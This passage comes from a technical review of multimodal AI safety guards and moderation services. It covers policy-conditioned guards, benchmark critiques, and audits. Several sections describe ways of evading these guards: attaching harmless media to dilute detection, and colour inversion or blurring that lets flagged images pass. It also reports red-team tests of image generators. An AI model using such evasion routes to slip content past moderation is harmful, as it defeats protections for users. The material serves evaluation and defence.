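GuardReasoner-Omni caught more harmful requests than Qwen3-Omni but also flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Both did worse as the number of inputs grew, partly because harmless inputs make a harmful one harder to detect. When Jiang and colleagues kept one harmful input fixed and added harmless ones, Qwen3-Omni's recall fell from 79% to 60% and GuardReasoner-Omni's from 73% to 56%. An attacker could exploit this by attaching a harmless photograph and clip to a harmful spoken instruction.

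PerceptGuard's training addresses this problem directly. The guard scores each input alone and then the whole request, and training penalises combinations of scores that don't make sense:

- If every input is harmless but the request is harmful, the whole should score at least 0.2 more than the riskiest input.
- If exactly one input is harmful, the whole should score at most 0.05 less than that input.
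- If everything is harmless, the whole should score at most 0.05 more than the riskiest input.

For example, if a harmless voice recording scores 0.1 and a harmless picture scores 0.2, but their combination is a harmful request, the request should score at least 0.4. A score of 0.3 brings a penalty of 0.1. Adding these rules to ordinary training on labels raised recall on the benchmark from 71.4% to 76.2%. Training the guard to write explanations and recognise the type of attack raised it to 86.1%, although the guard can give a verdict without writing anything.

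PerceptGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its developers trained it to recognise the same types of attack and combinations of harm that they built into the test. Its low false positive rate is still encouraging, since it shows that the guard didn't gain recall just by flagging more. If 1% of requests were harmful, though, a false positive rate of 8.6% would mean about ten false alarms for every correct one.

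AI models also had difficulty judging the finished videos. Jiang and colleagues asked three models whether each of 32,592 generated videos was harmful, and all three agreed on only 62%. The models missed some harm that came from sound and picture together, so the researchers relied on human experts, who all agreed on 96%. An operator that checks a video generator's output with a general-purpose model could miss the same kind of harm.

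The benchmark doesn't show whether a guard has to process the sound itself, because the text-only guards received only the original text, without transcripts of the audio. The benchmark has 6,350 requests with audio, much of it synthetic speech that a recogniser could transcribe. Qwen3Guard caught 35.5% of all the requests without access to the spoken part. Testing it with transcripts would show how much of the gap between it and the native audio guards comes from missing words rather than sound.

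## Guards that apply a policy written by the operator, 2026

Suppose a medical school's image library and a children's reading app receive the same photograph of an open abdomen during surgery. The library should accept it and the app should reject it, so a guard with one fixed definition of "unsafe" must be wrong for one of them. A policy-conditioned guard reads the operator's rules together with the picture, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the guard.

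Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, wrote rules of this kind for several sorts of service. If the photograph shows organs but no nudity, their policies on bodily exposure give these verdicts:

| Service | Rule on exposed organs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reference | Allowed | Pass |
| Creative community | Blocked unless medical or educational | Pass |
| General social media | Blocked | Block |
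| Family service | Blocked | Block |

Any vision-language model can accept a policy as text in its prompt. Following the policy is harder, because the verdict has to change whenever new rules change the right answer. LlavaGuard and Llama Guard both accept edited policies, but a good score under the usual policy doesn't show whether a guard's verdicts depend on the policy text. A tester can check this only by keeping the image the same and changing the rules.

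### Training and testing under five policies

Piao, Yan and colleagues ran such a test in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026). They made 62 pairs of pictures, each with an unsafe picture from LlavaGuard's test set and a harmless version made with an image editor, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the pictures under five policies written by Google's Gemini, from L1 (the most permissive) to L5 (the strictest). None breaks L1, while 59% break L5, which prohibits even a kiss.

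The table gives accuracy for L1, where F1 is meaningless because nothing is unsafe, and F1 for the others.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| QwenGuard 7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, without safety training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

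Llama Guard's perfect score under L1 doesn't show that it adapted to the policy, because it also flagged no violations under L2, L3 or L5. A guard that flagged every picture would score 74 under L5, higher than any model in the table. QwenGuard did worse than Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, under all five policies. In one example, QwenGuard rejected an antique revolver in what looked like a museum case, even though policy L2 explicitly allowed historical displays of firearms.

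Piao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL under one policy at a time and tested it under all five.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Labels under L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels under L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Labels under L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning under L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

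The L1 row is the extreme case of a general problem. Every correct answer under L1 was "safe", so the model learned to output "safe" for everything. If the same policy appears above every training example, the model can get every label right from the picture alone, so training doesn't teach it to use the policy. When an operator later replaces the policy, the guard still applies the definition it learned from the pictures.

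The other rows show smaller effects than the researchers suggest. Training on L5 mostly improved the model's accuracy on L5. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on L1 and 1 point on L2, which the researchers call "severe accuracy drops", and rose slightly on L3 and L4.

Their own remedy, a guard called SafeGuard-VL that they trained by reinforcement learning on edited pairs of pictures, also did little on this test. It scored 49.4 overall, compared with 48.7 for Qwen2.5-VL without this training. It scored higher under three policies and lower under two. The test has too few pictures for this difference to count as a measurable improvement.

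### Two thousand cases over 265 images

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, is a larger test with more realistic rules. It covers seven categories of risk, including nudity, violence, privacy and text in images, with 28 policies in total. The researchers separated what a picture shows from whether a policy allows it:

1. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed exposed organs or had a medical context. The majority answer counted.
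2. Each policy had a written description and an exact rule, such as "block if there are exposed organs and the context is not medical".
3. Software applied the rule to the recorded facts to get the correct verdict.

Each case gives the guard one picture and seven policies, one per category, and the picture counts as unsafe if any policy blocks it. The 2,000 cases use 265 pictures, so each picture appears with 7.55 sets of policies on average. All but three of the pictures are safe in some cases and unsafe in others.

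Half the cases are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. Song and colleagues therefore added a Policy Shift Score. For each picture and category, they pair every case that should be blocked with every case that should be allowed, and a pair counts only if the guard gets both right. Suppose two policies block the surgical photograph and three allow it. A guard that is right about both blocking policies and two of the three others gets four of the six pairs right, or 67%. A guard that always gives the same verdict on a picture scores 0, and one that chooses each verdict at random would score about 25.

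| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| QwenGuard 7B | 39.2 | 9.6 | 0.21 |
| SafeGuard-VL 7B | 51.0 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 57.9 | 10.5 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 |

All five existing guards did worse on the Policy Shift Score than random guessing would, because they mostly gave the same verdict on a picture whatever the policy. GuardReasoner-VL and GPT-5.4 have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4 correctly handled more than four times as many cases where a change of policy reversed the right verdict.

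The test format may have lowered some guards' scores. For example, Google designed ShieldGemma 2 to judge one policy per request, but each case here contains seven. The labels are also imperfect. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with 88% of the labels in one half of the test and 90% in the other.

### Random policies and paired policies

The researchers built PolicyShiftGuard, the guard in the last row of the table, and the figures are their own. They fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 4.8 on policy shifts before training. Their method removes the incentive to ignore the rules.

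The first stage trained the guard on 3,000 cases with varying policies. It also shuffled the order of the policies, their identifiers and the positions of the categories, to keep the guard from learning, say, that the third rule is usually the one that matters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this shuffling raised average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9. But it lowered the Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar policies by 9.7 points, so varying the training data was not enough on its own.

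The second stage used 1,908 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same picture, but one policy blocks it and the other allows it. Besides rewarding correct answers, training applied a penalty to each pair:

penalty = max(0, m − (unsafe score under the blocking policy − unsafe score under the allowing policy))

Here m is the gap that the developers want between the two scores. If m = 1 and the surgical photograph gets an unsafe score of 2.0 under the family policy and 1.6 under the medical one, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A guard that ignored the policy would give the picture the same score both times, so the penalty would always be the full 1, however accurately the guard identified what the picture shows.

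This penalty mattered more than the additional data. The 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9 after the first stage. Training it on the second-stage cases lowered F1 to 59.2 without the penalty and raised it to 76.9 with the penalty.

The second stage also lowered the guard's Policy Shift Score from 83.1 to 73.8 on the 16 policies it had already trained on, while raising it from 57.5 to 70.4 on the 12 it had never seen. This probably helps an operator who writes new rules and hurts one whose rules closely resemble the training policies.

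On unfamiliar policies, Gemini 3 Flash beat PolicyShiftGuard on the ordinary measures of accuracy (78.3% against 69.9%) and F1 (74.2 against 67.0). PolicyShiftGuard's overall lead in F1 therefore depends on the half of the test that uses its training policies. PolicyShiftGuard still led on the Policy Shift Score (70.4 against 55.9) and was over 30 times as fast. Only one of the unfamiliar policies, the medical one, covers nudity and bodily exposure, so the test doesn't show whether the guard can switch between two new rules of that kind.

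### SingGuard's fast and slow modes

Ant Group used a much larger collection, about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 with images, to train SingGuard to follow policies. For some samples, the developers edited a rule and relabeled the sample under the new policy. Adding a medical exemption can change a picture's label from unsafe to safe, while widening a rule can do the reverse. They also trained the guard on shortened or reworded policies and on policies with a single rule, which was sometimes unrelated to the picture. A guard that relied on its usual categories would get many of these examples wrong.

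The operator can run SingGuard in three ways:

- In fast mode, it gives a verdict and the title of the rule that the content breaks.
- In slow mode, it gives a provisional verdict, marks each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable, and then gives a final verdict.
- In hybrid mode, it stops after the provisional verdict if it is confident enough, and otherwise continues as in slow mode.

The software calculates confidence much like ShieldGemma 2's score, by comparing only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For example, if an operator requires a confidence of 0.9 and the software calculates 0.61, the operator would get the full analysis.

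In slow mode, the guard gives a verdict before its analysis, so the analysis may only justify that verdict. During reinforcement learning, the developers rewarded the final verdict and excluded the first word of the output, the provisional verdict, from the update. An answer that corrected a wrong provisional verdict could therefore still be rewarded. Choosing correctly between safe and unsafe accounted for 80% of the reward, and naming the right rule accounted for the rest.

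*SingGuard* reports an accuracy under changing rules of 0.7415 for SingGuard in slow mode, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL 8B, a general-purpose model. These are Ant Group's own figures, and SingGuard still gets about one verdict in four wrong. The correct verdict is "unsafe" for half of the 2,000 rule-change examples in its benchmark, so a guard that always gave the same answer would score 0.50.

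PolicyShiftGuard's developers reached the opposite conclusion about written reasoning. The version of their 7-billion-parameter guard that reasoned first averaged an F1 of 64.6, compared with 76.9 for the version that answered immediately. But they trained the reasoning version differently, and the two teams used different tests, so the disagreement could come from the training methods as much as from reasoning.

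### Nemotron 3.5 and Shieldstral

In the summer of 2026, two downloadable guards let operators use custom policies. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from June, has 4 billion parameters. It comes with default categories but accepts a custom policy in their place, and it can answer with or without writing out its reasoning. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, has 3 billion parameters and no fixed categories. It turns each policy into a yes-or-no question.

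A request to Shieldstral has three parts. The instruction sets the context and how strict to be, the query is the question to answer, and the document is the text, picture or both. The query for the children's app might be "Does this image show exposed internal organs?", and the one for the medical library might be "Does this image show exposed internal organs outside a medical or educational setting?"

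Shieldstral's answer is a single token, and its score is the same as ShieldGemma 2's with T = 1 and α = 0. The software can compute it directly from the model's raw values for "yes" and "no", called logits. The probability of each answer is e to the power of its logit, divided by a total S for the whole vocabulary. S cancels out of the score, which leaves

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

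Suppose the surgical photograph gets logits of 2.1 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no" with the app's question. The difference is 1.5, so the score is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. With the library's question, the logits might be 0.2 and 2.2, which gives a difference of −2 and a score of about 0.12. At the default threshold of 0.5, the app blocks the photograph and the library accepts it.

One sample program in Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, looks for the two answers among the 20 most likely tokens. If it finds neither, it gives both the same low value, which makes the score exactly 0.5. The program flags only scores above 0.5, so the content passes. An operator who copies the code should treat the absence of both answers as an error.

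Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), describes about 54.1 million training samples. Of these, 45.2 million are text from public collections, 4.4 million are synthetic text and 4.5 million include images. Mistral paired the same content with different questions to train the guard to base its answer on the question. For example, a message encouraging arson would appear once with a question about violence, where the correct answer is yes, and once with a question about some other harm, where it is no. A guard that answered yes to any unsafe content would get the second question wrong.

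The training for images is narrower. Mistral had a language model write about 2,000 questions, but they cover just 14 visual subcategories of sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. A picture with text was labelled "unsafe" if either the picture or the text was unsafe by itself. That rule can't produce examples of compositional harm, where the two are harmful only in combination, so Shieldstral may well miss it.

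Mistral reports an F1 of 91.3% on its own test of adaptability, which uses a different set of categories from the training data. The test cases are texts that a language model rewrote, and they check whether the guard can separate neighbouring harms such as physical violence and kidnapping. This says little about pictures, or about a rule with exceptions like the library's. For images, Mistral published F1 scores on three older tests:

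| Test | Shieldstral | Nemotron 3.5 | LlavaGuard 7B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 97.7 | 84.2 | 69.5 | 59.9 |
| UnsafeBench | 81.8 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 30.8 |
| LlavaGuard's test set | 72.0 | 70.0 | 81.4 | 21.9 |

Each of these tests mostly or entirely uses one fixed definition of harm, so the scores don't measure how well a guard follows a new policy. Mistral also ran Nemotron 3.5 with its default categories and its reasoning turned off, so the results don't cover its two distinctive features, custom policies and reasoning. On LlavaGuard's test set, the guard trained for the test set's policy was clearly the best.

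Mistral advises one policy per question. An operator with seven rules would then send seven requests for each picture, and each extra request adds another chance of a false alarm. The model card also describes an alternative, which is to list the categories in the instruction and ask only "Is this content unsafe?" This saves six requests but leaves much of the definition of "unsafe" to the guard, which the operator was trying to avoid.

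### Vague and conflicting rules

Even when a guard follows its policy perfectly, its results depend on how the operator wrote the policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using real posts and rules from the social network Bluesky. They gave general-purpose vision-language models either short definitions of each label, totaling 242 words, or longer versions with the reasons behind the policy and detailed rules and exceptions. The full text was 3,014 words long.

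With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. A bare label such as "graphic media" doesn't specify whether surgery counts, and these models mostly flagged such unclear cases. The extra text added little processing time, slowing one model from about 61 posts a minute to 49.

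On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for its base model, and giving it the longer, full policy did not close the gap. Only about 27 of the posts were harmful, so both figures are rough. If this was Llama Guard 4, which is much smaller than its base model, the size difference may also explain part of the gap. Still, the result agrees with the two policy-shift tests, and the researchers were not promoting a guard of their own.

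Models given the same policy can rely on different parts of it. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, to cite the rules behind their verdicts. Each cited about half of the 177 rules. When their verdicts differed on whether a post was rude, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions to it. An operator could prevent some of these disagreements by stating whether the definition or the exceptions take priority.

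The description of PolicyShiftBench's social media policy contains a conflict of this sort. It allows medical and educational content but blocks exposed internal organs, and the surgical photograph fits both categories. The exact rule blocks the photograph, but a guard given only the description could reasonably pass it, which the benchmark would count as an error. Writing the policy as conditions that software can evaluate, as Song and colleagues did, makes such conflicts easier to find before a guard has to resolve them.

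An exception can also allow too much. The same benchmark's medical policy blocks sexualised images of minors "unless the image is in medical/educational context", while its policies for other services make no exception. A guard that followed the medical policy exactly would allow such images in that context, though no service should accept them in any context. The exception should have covered only nudity, since doctors may need photographs of a child's body.

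When a guard has a fixed taxonomy, its developer decides what counts as harmful. A policy-conditioned guard leaves most of that decision to the operator, who should then be responsible for badly written rules, while the developer is responsible if the guard ignores a clear one. A third party may also have written part of the policy. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues took the details from Hive, whose software applies several of Bluesky's labels automatically. Hive's definitions of those labels therefore affect what Bluesky's users see flagged.

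An operator can separate these responsibilities by storing the exact policy text with every verdict. If a surgeon appeals a blocked photograph, a reviewer can check whether the guard misread the rule or the rule was wrong. Before changing a rule, the operator can run the old and new wording on the same few hundred pictures and review every verdict that changed, as well as any that should have changed but didn't.

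## Independent tests of guards and commercial moderation services, 2025 to 2026

Developers usually publish the first accuracy figures for a guard, based on data they chose and rules they wrote. Operators have different data and often different rules. Several outside teams have tested the two Llama Guard models that accept images, which makes these models a good check on how well developers' figures apply to other data and rules.

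Chi and colleagues measured an F1 of 93.8 out of 100 for Llama Guard 3 Vision when it classified responses in Meta's internal test. Liu and colleagues measured 41.43 for the same guard on responses in SPA-VL, a public dataset of images with questions and answers.

| Guard | Test | What the guard judged | F1 | F1 of the testers' own guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | SPA-VL | Responses | 41.43 | 73.22 |
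| Llama Guard 3 Vision | SPA-VL | Prompts | 54.86 | 85.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Harmful images (Liu and colleagues) | Pictures alone | 0.48 | 70.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | GuardTrace-VL's test | Question, reasoning and answer | 73.34 | 93.10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | GuardTrace-VL's test | Question, reasoning and answer | 79.55 | 93.10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | VLGuard | Single image-text pairs | 64.8 | 90.5 |
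| Llama Guard 4 | LLaVAShield's test | Users in conversations | 14.21 | 95.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 | LLaVAShield's test | Assistants in conversations | 28.21 | 92.24 |

The SPA-VL result for responses is less than half of what Meta reported in 2024 but fairly close to Meta's later figures. In the tests published with Llama Guard 4, the older guard had an F1 of about 30 on responses with one image.

The F1 scores on VLGuard don't show how rarely Llama Guard 4 flags harmless pairs. Huang and colleagues report that it had a recall of 48.1% and a precision of 99.59%. Combined with the published accuracy, these figures imply that it caught 481 of 1,000 harmful pairs and flagged 2 of 558 harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were harmful, it would catch 48 of them and raise about 35 false alarms. LLaVAShield, whose F1 is almost 26 points higher, would catch 99 and raise about 3,400 false alarms. An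 operator who suspends accounts automatically could reasonably choose Llama Guard 4. However, because the test had only 558 harmless pairs, the guard's actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.3%, which would mean about 130 false alarms in the same 10,000 pairs.

Mistral also tested Llama Guard 4 on VLGuard and got an F1 of 59.9. The five-point difference probably comes from how each team set up the test, and it is larger than some of the leads developers claim over their rivals.

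Huang and colleagues also used MM-SafetyBench, which contains only harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 49.4% of them when the key phrase appeared as text in a picture and 35.7% when a generated picture replaced the phrase. The guard seems to read embedded text better than it connects a question with what a picture shows. LLaVAShield caught 97.6% across all versions of the test, though a guard that flagged every request would have scored 100%.

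### Why one guard scores both 0.48 and 73

The F1 score of 0.48 out of 100 comes from 3,295 pictures without any text. A score that low means Llama Guard 3 Vision caught at most about 15 harmful pictures, whatever share of the set was harmful. *LlavaGuard* reports a similar result from its own test, in which Llama Guard 3 Vision had almost negligible recall and labelled nearly every image safe.

Meta advises against using the guard on images alone, and under most of its definitions a picture by itself isn't a violation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the guard would perform in a chatbot. Na also lists the 0.48 and calls it "a near-total failure". But he ran only his own guards, and his figures for the others match those Liu and colleagues had already published, so his 0.48 isn't a second measurement.

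A guard that flagged everything would have had an F1 of at least 63, because at least 46% of the examples were harmful, so Llama Guard 3 Vision's score of 73.34 is only modestly better. Xiang and colleagues also report that it was right on only 66.7% of the examples. Combined with Llama Guard 4's results on the same test, these figures imply that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged roughly 40% to 60% of the harmless examples, compared with 1.6% in Meta's test of responses. Many of the false alarms probably arose because the examples include the guarded model's reasoning, which may discuss a dangerous request at length before the model refuses it.

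Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on text prompts. Its F1 score was 79.0 on a dataset that OpenAI had published and 9.6 on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful behaviour. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in how the two datasets define harm.

Thresholds also affect the comparison. Llama Guard normally answers in words, so recording its answers gives only one combination of recall and false positive rate. On VLGuard it missed half the harm and raised almost no false alarms, which suggests a very high default threshold for flagging content. Huang and colleagues don't report how it performs at a lower threshold. Results at default settings depend both on how well each guard separates harmful from harmless content and on how high its developer set the threshold.

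A guard has an advantage on data that resembles its training set. GuardReasoner-VL's training data included 80% of the pictures that Liu and colleagues pooled for their image test, and the test used the other 20%. The training data also included half of SPA-VL's training set.

A test can also favor a guard by reusing the method used to prepare its training data. Huang and colleagues took 50 conversations that both LLaVAShield and GPT-5-mini had flagged and deleted the rules that each conversation broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". LLaVAShield rated all 50 safe, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user in 30% of them and the assistant in 34%. But LLaVAShield, unlike GPT-5-mini, had been trained on conversations edited this way.

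### Testers with a guard of their own

Every result in the table comes from a team presenting a rival guard, as do the tests by Mistral, Na and LlavaGuard's developers. This can bias a comparison even if everyone is honest, because the team chooses the test, often writes the labels, and is better at prompting its own model than its rivals'.

Comparisons in such papers are more trustworthy when neither model belongs to the testers. On VLGuard, GPT-5-mini's recall was 29 points higher than Llama Guard 4's, and it raised about eight more false alarms on the 558 harmless pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 71.2% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged about 44 harmless ones. The comparison with Llama Guard 4 isn't entirely fair, because the general-purpose models received the testers' rules in their prompt and Llama Guard 4 may have applied its own.

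On SPA-VL responses, OpenAI's service had an F1 of 47.21 and Microsoft's Azure service 39.35, close to Llama Guard 3 Vision's 41.43. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general-purpose model without safety training, scored 60.00. This suggests that SPA-VL's criteria for harm differ from those of all three dedicated products, rather than that Meta's guard has a fault specific to it.

*Protect* (2025), a paper on a guard for business software, reported that no standard public benchmark covered safety across text and other media. It therefore compared its guard with others on text alone. A limited comparison on images was still possible, because one of the other guards it tested, Llama Guard 4, accepts images.

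### Ordinary image changes and three commercial services

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues, who had no guard to promote, published an audit of three commercial services (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch) based on about 600,000 requests. They submitted each image unaltered and kept it only if the service flagged it. They then applied one of seven ordinary changes, such as blurring the image, adding noise or removing its colour, and submitted it again. These changes require no knowledge of the guard, unlike an optimised perturbation.

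The audit measures

attack success rate = flagged images that pass after the change / images flagged at first

Alecci and colleagues compared the three services using 1,000 images from a collection of pornography. The percentages in the table are attack success rates.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged at first | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
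| Reordering the colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverting the colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |

Inverting a photograph's colours makes it look like a film negative, but a person can still easily recognise the content. After inversion, Amazon's service passed 423 of the 962 images it had originally flagged. The auditors counted any moderation label from Amazon as a flag, so the service returned no label for those 423 images. For Google, they counted only ratings of "likely" or "very likely", and a different cut-off could have changed both its initial flags and its success rates.

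Changes of adjustable strength, such as noise, could reverse more verdicts. One of them reversed between 30% and 46% of each service's verdicts on images that still resembled the originals by a standard measure of similarity. With no limit on strength, blurring and noise eventually changed 86% to 100% of OpenAI's verdicts. These figures overstate the weakness, because a picture blurred beyond recognition may no longer be harmful.

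Colour inversion is fairly simple to counter, because inverting an image twice restores it. An operator could submit each upload together with an inverted copy, so that one of the two has natural colours. This doubles the number of requests and makes a false alarm more likely. Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several signals and sending uncertain cases to further checks or human reviewers, but they didn't test how well any defence works.

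### Results by type of harm

The auditors tested other kinds of harm only on OpenAI's service, which is free. They used 3,010 images from three UnsafeBench categories (sexual content, violence and self-harm) and 11,605 from Hateful Memes. The service initially flagged 704 of the UnsafeBench images and 1,337 of the Hateful Memes images. The table shows the attack success rate for each set.

| Change | Pornography | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
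|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Reordering the colour channels | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Inverting the colours | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

In UnsafeBench, changes reversed verdicts most often for self-harm, followed by sexual content. Verdicts on violence were the most stable in most comparisons.

Self-harm may be harder to recognise in an altered image, but the images' original scores could also explain the pattern. With a cut-off of 0.50, an image that originally scored 0.51 passes after a much smaller drop than one that scored 0.99. Images from a pornography collection are probably clear cases with high scores, and UnsafeBench has more borderline ones. The auditors report only whether the service flagged each image, so readers can't tell whether it is weaker at detecting self-harm or whether those images scored close to the cut-off to begin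 with.

The Hateful Memes result has a more basic problem. OpenAI's service doesn't check images for hate, so it must have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. Alecci and colleagues left out some UnsafeBench categories because the service doesn't cover them in images, but they kept the memes. The result therefore measures how stable the service's other verdicts are on memes, although they present it as evidence about content whose meaning depends on picture and words together.

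### Misses that the audit does not count

Alecci and colleagues started from each service's own verdicts because UnsafeBench's labels are disputed and the services follow different policies. This is a sensible way to measure robustness, but it ignores harmful images that a service passed at first.

If all 1,000 images in the first comparison were pornographic, OpenAI missed 88 before they were altered, Amazon 38 and Google 15. If the missed images also pass after colour inversion, total misses are 162 for OpenAI, 461 for Amazon and 77 for Google. More than half of OpenAI's total are images it had already missed before inversion, which its attack success rate of 8.11% excludes.

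A poor classifier can even score better on this measure than a good one. A service that flags only the 100 most obvious images out of 1,000, and still flags all of them after a change, has an attack success rate of zero despite missing 900 images. A service that flags 950 and stops flagging 50 of them after the change has an attack success rate of 5.3%, though it still catches nine times as many images as the first.

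The audit also doesn't count harmless images that a service flags only after they are altered, so a service could look robust because it flags nearly everything. The auditors don't report submitting unaltered images twice. If a service sometimes gives different verdicts on identical files, that variation could account for part of the smallest rates, such as Google's 0.81%.

The comparison between providers covers only pornography, so it doesn't show whether Amazon's weakness extends to other categories, such as violence. The auditors didn't test downloadable guards such as LlavaGuard or ShieldGemma 2.

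### Developers' tests and outside tests of image generators

In October 2026, EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reported that the security company White Circle had found newer image generators blocking fewer prohibited outputs than their predecessors. By contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card reports that the share of deliberately difficult prompts that led to an unsafe image reaching the user was lower for two new models, at 1.09% and 1.41%, than for the previous system, at 1.64%.

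Both findings can be true, because White Circle searched for ways around the safeguards, while OpenAI used prompts it designed to cover all its harm categories. OpenAI warns that its test doesn't reflect how often such prompts occur in real use.

OpenAI's figures also show why a tester should measure the generator separately from its guards. The previous system's safeguards blocked 23.1% of attempts and let unsafe images through in another 1.64%. If every blocked attempt would have produced an unsafe image, the safeguards stopped 93.4% of unsafe images. By the same calculation, the new models' safeguards stopped 95.3% and 93.2%. The second model's guards therefore did no better than before, and fewer unsafe images got through because the generator produced fewer of them.

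### What a sound evaluation would report

Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a research engineer at the AI security company White Circle, says that safety tests of image generators lack agreed minimum standards, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). The company's founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent third-party evaluations. White Circle could profit from such a requirement, but nearly all the evidence on Llama Guard comes from Meta or from developers of rival guards, which supports his proposal.

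An evaluation report should list who ran the test, who paid for it, which version of the guard was tested, and when. The version and date matter especially for services reached over the internet, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. The report should also give recall and the false positive rate separately, with the number of items behind each, and show how both change with the threshold. An operator can then work out what precision to expect given how common harmful content is on its own service, which it can't do from a single F1 score.

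The results should also distinguish failed tests from tests of inputs that a guard doesn't support. Liu and colleagues gave text-only guards a score of zero on images, where "not supported" would have been more accurate, and included the zeros in their averages. This lowered the score of WildGuard, a text-only guard, from 77.99 on text prompts to 40.17 overall.

An overall figure for a system with several checks doesn't show how much each check adds. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card gives a better breakdown. For the prohibited images that the generator produced in a test, it reports the share that the prompt check caught, the share that only the prompt check caught, the share that either the prompt check or the image check caught, and the share that both missed. Suppose the image check catches 85 of 100 such images and the prompt check catches 60, including 10 that the image check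 missed. Adding the prompt check then raises recall from 85% to 95%, and an operator can weigh that gain against the harmless requests the prompt check blocks.

A test report should describe its labels as thoroughly as the guards, including the full policy, how often annotators disagreed, which cases were borderline, and which training collections share a source with the test. *SafeAtlas-VL*, which presents a dataset of 1.5 million training examples and guards trained on it, argues that a plain safe-or-unsafe label hides ambiguous cases. Its labels rate the image, the user's request and the response separately on a five-level scale. A tester could count the middle level as harmful, then as harmless, and see whether the ranking of guards changes. GuardTrace-VL's test counted its middle rating as harmful, so the same check there would show how much the lead of the developers' own guard depends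 on that choice.

A robustness test should start with all the harmful images, even those the guard misses, and a similar number of harmless ones. The tester would submit every image twice unaltered, to measure ordinary variation, and once after each change. Reporting recall and the false positive rate before and after each change would show whether the guard resists it, already missed the images, or keeps its recall only by also flagging harmless images.

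## Classifiers for abusive images that no hash database contains, 2026

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic depictions of abuse (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). Jacques (2026) reports in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that the total was 14% higher than in 2024 and that 3,443 of the items were videos, which leaves 4,586 images. The IWF then found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*), so the monthly rate more than doubled. Some of that growth could come from better searching, because hotline figures reflect how much abuse people detect and report, not how much exists. ROOST's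 *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) raises this caution about such counts in general.

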